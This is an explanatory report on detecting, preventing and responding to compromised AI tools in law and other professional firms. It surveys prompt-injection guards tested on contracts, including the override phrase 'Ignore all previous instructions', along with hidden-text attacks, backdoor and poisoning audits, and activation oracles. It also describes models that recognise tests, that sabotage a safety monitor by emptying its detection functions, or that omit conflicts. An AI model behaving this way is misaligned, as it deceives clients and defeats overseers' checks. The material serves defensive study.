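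Even reviewers who catch many errors may not realise someone has attacked the tool. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, the participants, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Suppose reviewers with the same error rates saw 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them corrupted by an attacker and the rest correct. They would reject 50 of the corrupted recommendations and about 1,650 of the correct ones, so only about 3 per cent of their rejections would result from the attack.

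## How well compromise can be detected

Reviewers can rarely tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, so a firm has to look for attacks directly. It can screen documents before its AI tool reads them, test the tool's answers, or examine the model and its training data.

### Guards that screen contracts

A prompt injection guard is a program that screens text for injected instructions before the main model reads it. Most guards are small language models that give each passage a score between 0 and 1. A guard's recall is the share of real attacks it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Developers built most guards for chat. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven guards on legal contracts and published the first false positive rates for such documents in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*.

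The researchers used 683 commercial contracts from a contract-review service and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Most guards read each contract in chunks of 512 tokens, and a contract counted as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5. The researchers then took 60 contracts from each set and inserted nine hostile instructions, one at a time. One instruction told any AI reviewing the agreement to record that it contained no service-level commitments (promises about things like uptime and response times).

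The last column of the table shows how many of these attacks each guard caught when the researchers set its threshold to flag only 1 per cent of clean contracts. The final row shows the results of a search for five wording patterns, such as "disregard previous instructions". This search has no adjustable threshold.

| Detector | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Attacks caught in private contracts |
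|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 38.0% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 1.0% | 0.2% | 21.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Five search patterns | 0.3% | 0% | 22.2% |

Another guard, DistilBERT, flagged 92.4 per cent of the private contracts and every public one. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 had no false positives, but only because it flagged almost nothing. Horizon Labs' guard, trained on attacks inside documents, had the best recall. But its scores tended to rise even when the researchers added harmless text, such as a clause about sending notices, so it was partly reacting to any change in the contract.

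Three further insertions made false claims about what a reviewer needed to consider, without giving any instruction. They claimed, for example, that lawyers for both sides had already approved the relevant terms, or that a side letter contained those terms and put them outside the review. The guards caught essentially none of these. If the hidden line in Belmont's register claimed only that the firm had cleared the shareholders, it would contain almost nothing for a guard to detect.

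Heimann and colleagues also gave the chunks to two general-purpose models from Anthropic and asked whether each contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every contract with a hostile instruction above its clean original and flagged no clean contracts. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly as well, but in at least 80 per cent of cases it also flagged a harmless request to include the agreement's effective date in any summary. When Opus checked what Haiku had flagged, the two together caught 90 per cent of the hostile instructions and stopped flagging the harmless request, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. Both models also caught some of the false claims about the scope of the review, and Haiku caught more than Opus.

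The three researchers work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, so they have a commercial interest in how firms screen contracts. They also wrote the attacks and the prompt for the Claude models, which could have made the prompt fit the attacks unusually well. In their favour, they had a model from another company write extra attacks without seeing theirs, and they published their test material and the results for the public contracts. Others can easily check the guards' poor performance. The success of the Claude models is less certain, because nobody in the study tried to design an attack to fool them.

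### Why contract language confuses guards

Guards look for language that gives orders, which is common in contracts. The phrase "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" raised ProtectAI v2's score almost as much as "Ignore all previous instructions" did. But neither that phrase nor replacing "must" with "shall" had much effect on most guards, so legal wording does not explain every failure. The two guards with the most false alarms flagged almost any piece of a contract once it reached about 24 tokens, which is often less than a sentence.

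False alarms are more likely in longer documents, because one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole document. The typical contract in the study had 13 chunks. If a guard wrongly flagged 1 per cent of chunks, independently of each other, it would wrongly flag about 12 per cent of contracts of that length.

Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences, varying the instruction and its wording, to find out what the guards were responding to. Opus flagged the harmful instructions 98 percentage points more often than a harmless one. The gap was 28 points for Wolf Defender, the best guard on this measure, and zero for several others. Adding "Ignore all previous instructions" greatly raised the scores of most guards that were not already near the maximum. Seven of the eleven guards gave an instruction a lower score when it addressed an AI system by name instead of "you", although addressing the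 AI is usually a sign of an attack.

Some guards detected an attack on its own but missed it inside a contract. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four bluntest attacks when tested on them alone, but only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained them. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with general-purpose detectors on résumés, where the ordinary text masked the short hidden passage.

A detector's good score on one kind of document is weak evidence that it will work on another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the records that AI agents receive from tools such as email and banking software. Horizon Labs' guard caught 82 per cent of attacks in one simulated setting and all of them in another. It raised almost no false alarms in those settings, but flagged 15 per cent of the private contracts that contained no attack. PIGuard caught 95 per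 cent of the attacks in a well-known benchmark but only 2 per cent in one of the agent settings. Its developers had trained it on more than 1,000 examples from that benchmark.

Liu's results also show that the Claude models' success does not extend to all language models. Two much smaller general-purpose models, with seven and eight billion weights, caught between 54 and 78 per cent of the attacks in the agent settings, fewer than the best dedicated guards. Asking a language model to look for manipulation therefore does not guarantee better detection than a dedicated guard provides, and a firm should test any detector on its own documents before relying on it.

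### Text that a human reader cannot see

A detector can look for text that the software reads but a person cannot see, which avoids the need to judge legal language. Brazil's Galileu caught hidden text in court filings, and *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes an openly available tool for finding it.

PhantomLint extracts the text from a file and looks for passages that resemble a short list of known attack phrases. It then makes an image of the part of the page containing each suspicious passage and uses optical character recognition to read the visible words. Any words in the extracted text that are missing from the image must be hidden. This works whether the text is white, off the page or covered by a picture. In 26 artificial documents, PhantomLint found hidden text of every kind that Murray tried.

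Murray then ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted for a machine learning conference in 2025. It flagged three, all false alarms, for a false positive rate of about 0.09 per cent. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them by then or PhantomLint missed them.

PhantomLint also found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, including 65 CVs and 42 research preprints. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Murray had found most of the documents by searching the web for known attack phrases, and PhantomLint's own list contains similar phrases. Belmont's hidden line, which says that the firm has cleared the shareholders, is unlike anything on the list, so PhantomLint might never compare it with the page, even though the comparison would expose it at once.

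A law firm could compare every passage instead, but this would take more computing time, and faint print and unusual characters would cause more false alarms.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector's usefulness also depends on how many documents contain an attack. Suppose a firm screens 100,000 contracts, 100 of which contain an injection. A detector with 90 per cent recall catches 90 of these. If its false positive rate is 5 per cent, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean contracts. Fewer than 2 in 100 of its 5,085 alarms are real.

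The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

where r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate, the share of documents that contain an attack. When attacks are rare, f matters far more than r. Raising the recall in the example from 90 to 100 per cent would add only ten real alarms, while lowering the false positive rate to PhantomLint's 0.09 per cent would leave about 92 false ones. Almost half the alarms would then be real.

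If a lawyer spent five minutes checking each of the 5,085 alarms, the work would take about 424 hours, and nearly all the flagged contracts would be harmless. People who see mostly false alarms tend to stop checking carefully, so the lawyer could miss the 90 real attacks that the guard flagged. Blocking every flagged contract automatically would be worse for the firm's clients, because it would hold up almost 5,000 legitimate ones.

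Nobody has published how often real contracts contain attacks. If the rate were the 1 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés, about 15 per cent of the same guard's alarms would be real. If it were about one in 150,000, as in the Brazilian court's search of its filings, the firm would probably have no attacks to find and would still get 5,000 alarms. The court's software did much better, since people confirmed about a third of the filings it flagged.

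Using a second detector to check the first one's alarms makes them much more reliable. If the second had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, 81 attacks and about 250 false alarms would remain, so roughly one alarm in four would be real. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the two detectors are likely to misclassify the same contracts.

The small number of tests also limits what Opus's perfect record can show. Haiku's reported false positive rates of 1.67 per cent on the private contracts and 5 per cent on the public ones match one and three contracts out of 60, and no whole number out of 683 or 510 gives the same percentages. The Claude models therefore seem to have read only 60 clean contracts from each set. A detector that wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of clean contracts would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none in a sample of 120,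 but would flag about 2,500 in 100,000. Opus may be far better than that, but a firm would need to run it on thousands of clean contracts to know.

### Testing a tool on fixed ethical cases

A firm can also test its tool's behavior without knowing how an attack might have reached it. It would write cases with agreed answers, such as a share register that contains a known conflict of interest, and run them while it had good reason to trust the tool. It would then rerun them regularly and after every update. This could reveal a rewritten system prompt or altered weights, but not an instruction hidden in a live client's document, because the test files would not contain it.

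If the tool misbehaves on a share p of cases, the chance that a single test misses the problem is 1 − p. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the tests catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A tester needs 29 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects 10 per cent of cases. The same chance requires 299 tests if the fault affects 1 per cent of cases, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1 per cent. The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the proportion of cases affected.

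The formula is valid only if the test cases resemble the firm's real work and someone recognises each failure. Running a single case 299 times does not meet the first condition, because it shows only how the tool handles that case.

If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the tests, p is zero and no number of tests will detect it. Arden's lawyers could improve their chances by inserting every name on the firm's client list into the same test register, one at a time. With 2,000 clients, that would take 2,000 short tests and would expose a backdoor that reliably responded to one client's name. It would not expose a backdoor triggered by a date, a turn of phrase or two names together.

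Uncompromised models also make mistakes, so a firm has to compare error rates, which takes many more tests than finding a single error. Suppose a tool normally gets 8 per cent of cases wrong and an attack raises this to 9 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is about the rate at which the models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study changed their verdicts without any interference. By the usual statistical standard, the firm would need about 12,200 tests before the attack and 12,200 after it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Using the same cases both times reduces the number, because some of the variation between cases cancels out.

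Testing for loyalty requires pairs of cases that differ only in who benefits. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this test for money-like assets such as Bitcoin. Researchers swapped the assets' attributes to separate a model's response to an asset's name from its response to what the asset does. An adviser could similarly swap the names of two funds and leave their fees and returns unchanged. If the tool still recommends the same name, its advice is based on the name.

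Even this result would not prove that an attacker was responsible. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven leading models consistently favoured certain shares, such as Apple and Microsoft, so a modest planted preference could be statistically hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes a test in which Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

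Recent models also often identify a case as a possible test, and may then behave better than they would with a real client. An attacker could exploit this by training a backdoor to stay inactive when a case looks artificial. Test files should therefore look like real matters, with the usual length and irrelevant material, and should reach the tool by the same route as client documents.

A more flexible approach is to have another AI agent question the model and follow up on anything odd. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an audit that exposed models trained to sabotage their work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of these models made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. The main limitation, according to the blog, is that the audit dealt with overt sabotage. A conflict report that leaves out one shareholder would be much harder to notice.

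### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

A vendor can look for poisoned examples before training begins, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that harmful training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. An auditor may never see the training data, but can look for poisoning by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, using a method that Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed in *Localize-and-Detect*.

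The method is for attacks that plant content in one type of task, such as a particular name in every poem. These attacks have no trigger phrase, because the task itself sets off the behaviour. The auditor begins with a list of candidate tasks (141 in the main experiments) and several prompts for each. Both models read the same text, and at every position the auditor compares the probabilities they give to the next token. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

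D = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where P and Q are the two models' sets of probabilities and M is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one set of probabilities stands in for another. D is zero when the models agree exactly and rises as they diverge. The auditor averages it over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest scores.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes these probabilities too, so in the second stage the auditor examines what the models write. The auditor collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks and searches for words or phrases that the fine-tuned model repeats and the original never uses. If one appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers, the auditor reports poisoning and names the task.

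Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, half based on Meta's Llama and half on Alibaba's Qwen. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, which planted an animal, a place, a name or a year. The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models.

Many of the attacks that the audit missed had hardly worked. The audit identified 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model often wrote "make sure" when it summarised conversations. When the researchers skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks for repeated words, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because searching more tasks turns up more coincidences.

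The auditor must be able to query both models and see the probabilities of at least the five most likely tokens at each position, but does not need the model's weights or internal state. A vendor that fine-tunes an open model can easily arrange this. A law firm could do it only if the vendor named the original model and gave access to those probabilities. Access to internal states did not help much in this study. When Sun and colleagues ranked the tasks by changes in those states, the right task reached the top three for at most 29 Llama models, compared with 73 when they used the probabilities. Ranking by internal states did better only when the auditor also had clean models with similar fine-tuning.

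The audit's results depend on which tasks are on its list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task, the audit passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. An attacker can also vary the wording. In one test, the planted name rotated among five aliases, none of which appeared often enough to raise an alarm.

The experiments planted names, places and other simple content, and did not test ethical judgment. The method should work well on a financial tool that keeps recommending one fund, because the fund's name would keep turning up. It is poorly suited to Arden's assistant, whose backdoor makes it leave a name out. The second stage searches for words that the fine-tuned model has added, so it is likely to miss an omitted warning.

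False alarms are a smaller problem in auditing models than in screening contracts. A false alarm rate of one in 30 would be unworkable for a firm that screened 100,000 documents, but a vendor may audit only a few models a year and can investigate each alarm properly.

### Asking questions about a model's internal state

An auditor who can read a model's internal states, called activations, can try to find out what the model has learned but does not reveal. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-English questions about activations.

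The oracle is a copy of the original model with extra training. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations, then scales them to match the oracle's own activations and adds them to those at marked places in a question put to the oracle. The question might be whether the text is positive, or what information the model is concealing. The extra training used about a million examples, including questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in guessing the words before or after a passage.

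The oracles were then tested on models with secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never stated it, as in the game Taboo. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. Other models followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracles were right about these 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent. The oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model during training, so these results suggest a fairly general ability, but the success rates are too low for an auditor to trust a single answer.

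The test closest to professional ethics used six models trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and those of its original on the same harmless prompt. An auditing agent then used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed, and scored about 2 out of 5 on average. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the subject, such as risky finance, but a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that higher scores may not have been possible, because most of these models did not show emergent misalignment.

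Learning that someone has trained a model on finance would help a vendor if the model was supposed to review contracts, but not if it was supposed to give financial advice. The vendor of Arden's assistant already knows that its model learned from conflict reviews and needs to know whether some of those reviews were dishonest.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, the oracles also guess, often wrongly, without indicating that they are unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a reliable confidence score would let an auditor set aside doubtful answers, but that some confident answers would still be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a useful check in which researchers give an oracle activations from the same words in different contexts. If its answers don't change, it is probably responding to the words alone.

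Detection performance also varies widely between models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an oracle to detect lies by eight models with hidden goals, with the threshold set to allow a 2 per cent false positive rate. The oracle caught 18 of 282 lies (6 per cent) by one model and between 13 and 99 per cent of the lies by the other seven. A vendor would not know in advance how well the method would work on its own model.

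Oracles might help auditors test models that recognise when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers ask with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may be biased towards the last option. An auditor could use the answers to discard test cases that the model had recognised.

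All of this requires access to activations, which the developer has and anyone running an open-weight model can record. A firm that rents a closed model would have to ask its supplier to do the audit. Training an oracle takes relatively little compute, about 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with eight billion weights and 90 hours on a newer one for a model with 70 billion. Choosing what to ask is harder. An auditor who suspected Corran could run the assistant on Belmont's register and ask the oracle whether the model had detected a match that it did not report. Without that suspicion, the auditor would have no particular reason to choose a document that mentions Corran, and the backdoor would stay inactive while the oracle read the model's activations.

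## Preventing compromise and limiting its effects

Even a careful audit can miss a backdoor, so a firm needs safeguards that work even when nobody has noticed an attack. It can make documents, prompts and weights harder to corrupt, and limit what a corrupted tool can do. Most of these measures come from established security practice, and the official guidance recommending them gives no figures for how well they work.

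### What official guidance asks for

In advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells developers to rely mainly on ordinary code to limit what an AI system can do, because it applies the same rule whatever the model outputs. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, extends this thinking to poisoned models in its taxonomy of attacks. It recommends treating any model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage from harmful output. These measures are optional, and NIST warns that current defences against injection do not give full protection.

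ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which European countries were due to adopt by 30 September 2026, requires developers to test a system before releasing it and to keep an audit trail of its models, datasets and prompts. Organisations that run the system must log what it and its users do and have a tested recovery plan. But ETSI only recommends a log of changes to system prompts and the ability to restore "a known good state". Arden's lawyers would need both after an intruder rewrote their assistant's prompt, so a firm should ask its vendor specifically about these two measures.

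In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent not ready for use if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that further advice in August called for isolated environments, human oversight and tight access controls. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, passed that advice on to its members.

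A conflict check involves sensitive data and is not low-risk, so a strict reading of the joint guidance would stop a firm from letting an agent clear a matter by itself. An assistant that only drafts a report for a partner does not clear the matter, but it can do much the same harm by leaving Corran out of the report.

### Giving the model only what a person can see

A firm can remove most hidden text by turning each page into an image and reading it with optical character recognition. The model then receives the words visible on the page, without the white text, metadata or invisible characters in the original file. In Arden's case, this would remove the instruction to ignore the shareholders, so the assistant would read the same register that a partner would see.

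The argument for this is based on how files work rather than on trials in law firms. Character recognition can misread a name or a percentage, and it discards things that lawyers sometimes need, such as tracked changes, spreadsheet formulas and creation dates. The firm should therefore also keep the original file.

It should also compare the two versions and report any difference, as PhantomLint does, instead of silently deleting the hidden text. The model itself is unlikely to mention the hidden text, as the Wharton trials showed.

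Smith suggests that parties to a lawsuit could search the disclosed documents for instructions, and that lawyers should judge the risk partly by a document's source. Providers told Smith that their platforms treat uploaded documents as untrusted reference material, but accepted that no system can certify a document as free of injection. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He is also wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

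None of these measures would help against a visible false statement, such as a line saying that Corran had sold its shares. Only another source, such as an official company filing, could expose it.

### Separating reading from acting

A document that gets past these checks does less damage if the model reading it has little power. Smith describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A single email could make the assistant leak sensitive data, even if the user never opened it. The assistant was dangerous because it could both read emails from strangers and access private information.

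David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Belmont cannot search the firm's client list, so a model reading Belmont's register should not be able to search the list either.

Arden's assistant needs both the register and the client list, so the firm would have to divide the work. NIST describes systems that use several models with different permissions, or that let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface. For example, one model could read the register and enter each shareholder's name and percentage in a two-column form. It would have no access to the client list and could not send messages or save notes. An ordinary program would then compare each name on the form with the client list.

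The hidden line could not make that program skip a name, but it might make the model leave Corran off the form. The program can catch this by checking that the percentages add up to 100. Without Corran's 30 per cent they would come to 70, and the program would stop and call a person. To get past this check, an attacker would also have to make the model inflate the other holdings, which a person could discover by comparing a few of them with the register.

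This design gives up some of a language model's usefulness. The form has no space for a footnote saying that one shareholder holds its shares for someone else. The program would also miss Corran if the register used its former name and the client list didn't include that name. David C refers developers to two 2025 papers on safer designs, one by Debenedetti and colleagues and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

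### Protecting system prompts and memory

McKinsey's Lilli kept its system prompts in the same database as its users' messages. A firm can instead store prompts separately and give the running application read-only access to them. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the application could then use it to read the prompts but not to rewrite them. The few people who may edit a prompt should give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the system should record each change in a log they can't alter. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends that agents have no write access to logs.

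Access also needs regular review. In a hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad powers and checks them only when it deploys the agent. An intruder later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name.

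A digital signature can reveal an edit that gets past these controls. The software computes a hash of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters the prompt. The person who approves the prompt signs the hash with a secret key kept off the server. Before each session, the software checks that the live prompt matches the signature. An intruder who controlled the database could replace the prompt and any hash stored beside it, but could not produce a valid signature without the key. ETSI requires organisations to authenticate AI components and control their versions, but does not mention signed prompts.

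The signature proves only that someone approved the wording, which may still be unsound. The edit in Arden's case limited the conflict check to majority owners, and a busy approver might mistake this for a sensible way to reduce false alarms. Running a fixed set of test cases before signing would help, because a case with a 30 per cent shareholder would fail. An intruder who took over the program that checks signatures could still disable it.

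Signatures are less useful for memory, which is supposed to change as people work. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved notes, delete any they do not recognise and clear the memory if they have clicked a suspicious link. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can also turn memory off. Microsoft gives no figures for how well these controls work, and acknowledges that people who suspect a problem may not know how to check.

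A firm shouldn't leave this to each adviser. Its software could record where every note came from, ask the user before saving one, and delete notes when a matter ends. It could also limit memory to style preferences and exclude preferred sources or suppliers. That would block the fund company's instruction, but advisers would have to repeat some legitimate preferences. Turning memory off completely would be safer still, but they would then have to explain each matter again in every session.

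### Checking models and training data

The same kind of hash can protect a model's weights. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, so that a vendor can check its copy against the published hash before loading the model. A mismatch would expose a doctored download or a file that someone had replaced on the vendor's server. The published hash must come from a source the attacker doesn't control, since an attacker who can replace both the model and its hash can make the altered model pass the check.

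NIST recommends checking training data collected from the web against hashes recorded by the dataset's publisher. If an attacker buys a lapsed domain and replaces its pages, the new pages won't match the recorded hashes. The check can't detect pages that were already poisoned when the publisher recorded them. NIST also suggests filtering out poisoned examples, but warns that finding them in a large collection may be very difficult.

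Developers therefore need records that they can search later. ETSI notes that poisoned data will probably be discovered after training, if at all. It requires developers to document how they obtained public data, and recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection. If the vendor of Arden's assistant had recorded who supplied each conflict review, it could trace a suspect contractor's batch and find every model trained on it, though it would need other evidence to identify which contractor to suspect.

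Eclypsium's attack on a running server requires different safeguards. The operator should turn on the hardware's memory protections and keep the server's management controller off networks that outsiders can reach. ETSI's general rules on access and infrastructure apply, but the standard does not specifically address this kind of tampering. A firm that rents a hosted model can do little except ask its supplier about these settings and write the answers into the contract.

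### Limits outside the model

Safeguards that rely on the model's judgment can fail when that judgment does. A short safety reminder in the prompt reduced harmful choices in the Mount Sinai study, but an intruder who can edit the prompt can delete the reminder. NIST warns that a second model used to monitor the first can fail in the same cases.

Ordinary code enforces the Doctronic pilot's fixed list of drugs, so the list holds even if a patient completely fools the chatbot. Code can also check a model's answers against reference facts, and Alber and colleagues caught most of the harmful answers from poisoned medical models this way. But reference facts can't show whether a recommendation to settle a lawsuit puts the client's interests first.

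A list of forbidden actions also can't catch an omission, because when the assistant leaves out Corran, it attempts nothing that code could block. The firm instead has to prevent anyone from opening a matter until a separate conflict check is complete. For that check, staff could take the owners' names from official company filings and search the client list themselves, without using the assistant or Belmont's register. Approval from a second partner who had read only the assistant's report would add almost no protection.

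The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that the people who design or run a system, rather than the agent itself, should decide when human approval is needed. If Arden's assistant chose which matters needed human review, an attacker could corrupt that choice too.

Accountants apply the same principle when they stop one person from both requesting and approving a payment. Oliver argues in *Rethinking internal controls in the age of AI* that if a company's only controls are AI controls, someone can bypass them with a sentence or two, and that accountants should treat this as a deficiency. Leading models now resist such simple attacks much better than this suggests, but relying only on AI controls is still a deficiency because controls also have to work against more skilled attackers.

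The table shows how the main safeguards would perform against each version of the attack on Arden's lawyers.

| Safeguard | Hidden line in the register | Edited system prompt | Backdoor from poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model only visible text | Removes the line | No effect | No effect |
| Checking the prompt's signature | No effect | Reveals the edit, unless the attacker can sign prompts | No effect |
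| Comparing the weights with a published hash | No effect | No effect | Misses it if the poisoning came before the hash |
| Adding up the shareholdings on the form | Reveals that an owner is missing | Reveals that an owner is missing | Reveals that an owner is missing |
| A conflict check without the assistant | Finds Corran | Finds Corran | Finds Corran |

The last two are the most useful because they do not depend on how the attacker got in. But adding up the shareholdings fails if the model also changes the other figures. The separate check fails if Corran holds its shares through a company that official filings do not connect to it, or if someone has deleted Corran from the client list. Both also catch only conflicts that a name can reveal. The firm would still need a lawyer's judgment to notice that the assistant had tilted its advice on price or timing towards Belmont.

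### What the safeguards cost

A separate conflict check takes time on every matter, nearly all of which will be free of attacks. If a firm opens 2,000 matters a year and each check takes 20 minutes, the total is about 667 hours. The firm might spend some of that time on conflict checks anyway, so the extra time depends on how much of the checking it had hoped to hand over to the assistant.

Rigid rules also cause false alarms, for example when rounded shareholdings add up to 99.9 per cent or an unrelated company has a name similar to a client's. The firm can allow a small margin in the total, but a large one would let an attacker hide a small shareholder.

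Some defences make the model slower or less capable. One method that NIST describes runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers, which multiplies the number of model calls and may lower the quality of the result. Rewording a document before the model reads it can also take a lot of computation, and a small change to a contract's wording may alter its meaning.

Logging can expose confidential information, which is a particularly serious risk for professionals. David C suggests that developers may need to keep the model's full input and output to identify suspicious activity. In a law firm, this would create another large store of privileged material for an intruder to reach, like the chat messages at McKinsey. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find anything useful. A firm could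 keep full records for a short time and only the prompt version, sources and actions for longer, but an attack discovered late would then be harder to investigate.

### Retraining or restoring a compromised model

A vendor that discovers a compromise may try to train the bad behaviour out of the model. One appealing method is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related versions of a question. It needs few or no human-written answers and often trains the model on its own answers. This might make the model's moral verdicts less sensitive to wording, but the model can still give the same wrong verdict on every version of a question.

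*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute on how consistency training affects models that already misbehave. The researchers fine-tuned open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in controlled ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again. Emergent misalignment fell in 72 per cent of the relevant runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent. The researchers tested sycophancy by recording whether the model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

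One method trained a model to keep the same internal state whether or not the prompt contained a misleading cue. It reduced emergent misalignment by 17.2 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 18.8 points.

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. In a simplified example of how this could happen, a model leaves out a conflict in 70 per cent of its answers, and the vendor trains it on the majority result from three independent answers. That majority result will leave out the conflict about 78 per cent of the time. If the model starts at 30 per cent, the figure falls to about 22 per cent. The real methods are more complicated, and choosing between candidate answers explained little of the overall pattern. But sycophancy did not rise when the models trained on their own answers without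 selection, so selection may have contributed where it did rise.

The finding is a reason for caution about retraining, but it doesn't prove that retraining always fails. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama but hardly at all in versions that had already learned to follow instructions, as most commercial assistants have. Africa and Mani did not test backdoors, but an assistant that reliably leaves out Corran has the kind of stable fault that consistency training might preserve. Retraining can also cause new problems. On a separate test, the models' compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, though from almost zero. A vendor that retrains a model should therefore repeat all its safety tests, including those the model passed before.

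Restoring a known good version is more predictable. The vendor first takes the assistant out of use and saves a copy of its prompt, memory and weights for investigators. It then finds the last version from before the attack, runs the fixed test cases on it and closes the route the attacker used. Clearing memory takes more judgment than restoring a prompt, because deleting every note saved since the attack also removes legitimate ones.

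If a model's fine-tuning data was poisoned, the vendor can go back to the original weights and retrain without the suspect examples, provided it kept those weights and a record of who supplied the data. This would not help if the poison was already in the developer's pretraining data. The firm would then have to switch to a different model or rely on checks outside the model.

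## What firms owe clients when a tool has been compromised

Restoring an assistant corrects its future reports, but the firm has already relied on earlier ones. Professional rules usually hold the firm responsible for that work even if an attacker caused the fault. Few of these rules mention attacks on AI, and those that cover security breaches mostly assume the intruder stole something.

### Why responsibility stays with the professional

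Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including knowledge of the risks of relevant technology. Rule 1.6(c) requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information, and Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover supervising colleagues and outside help. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new duties, and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

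One practical reason to hold the firm responsible for a compromised tool is that the client did not choose it and usually can't inspect it, while the firm can test it, limit it or stop using it. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers should reassess a tool as it changes and supervise it more closely the more it does by itself. Under the guidance, competence requires keeping control of strategic decisions as well as catching invented citations. A lawyer loses some of that control when an assistant determines which conflicts are worth mentioning.

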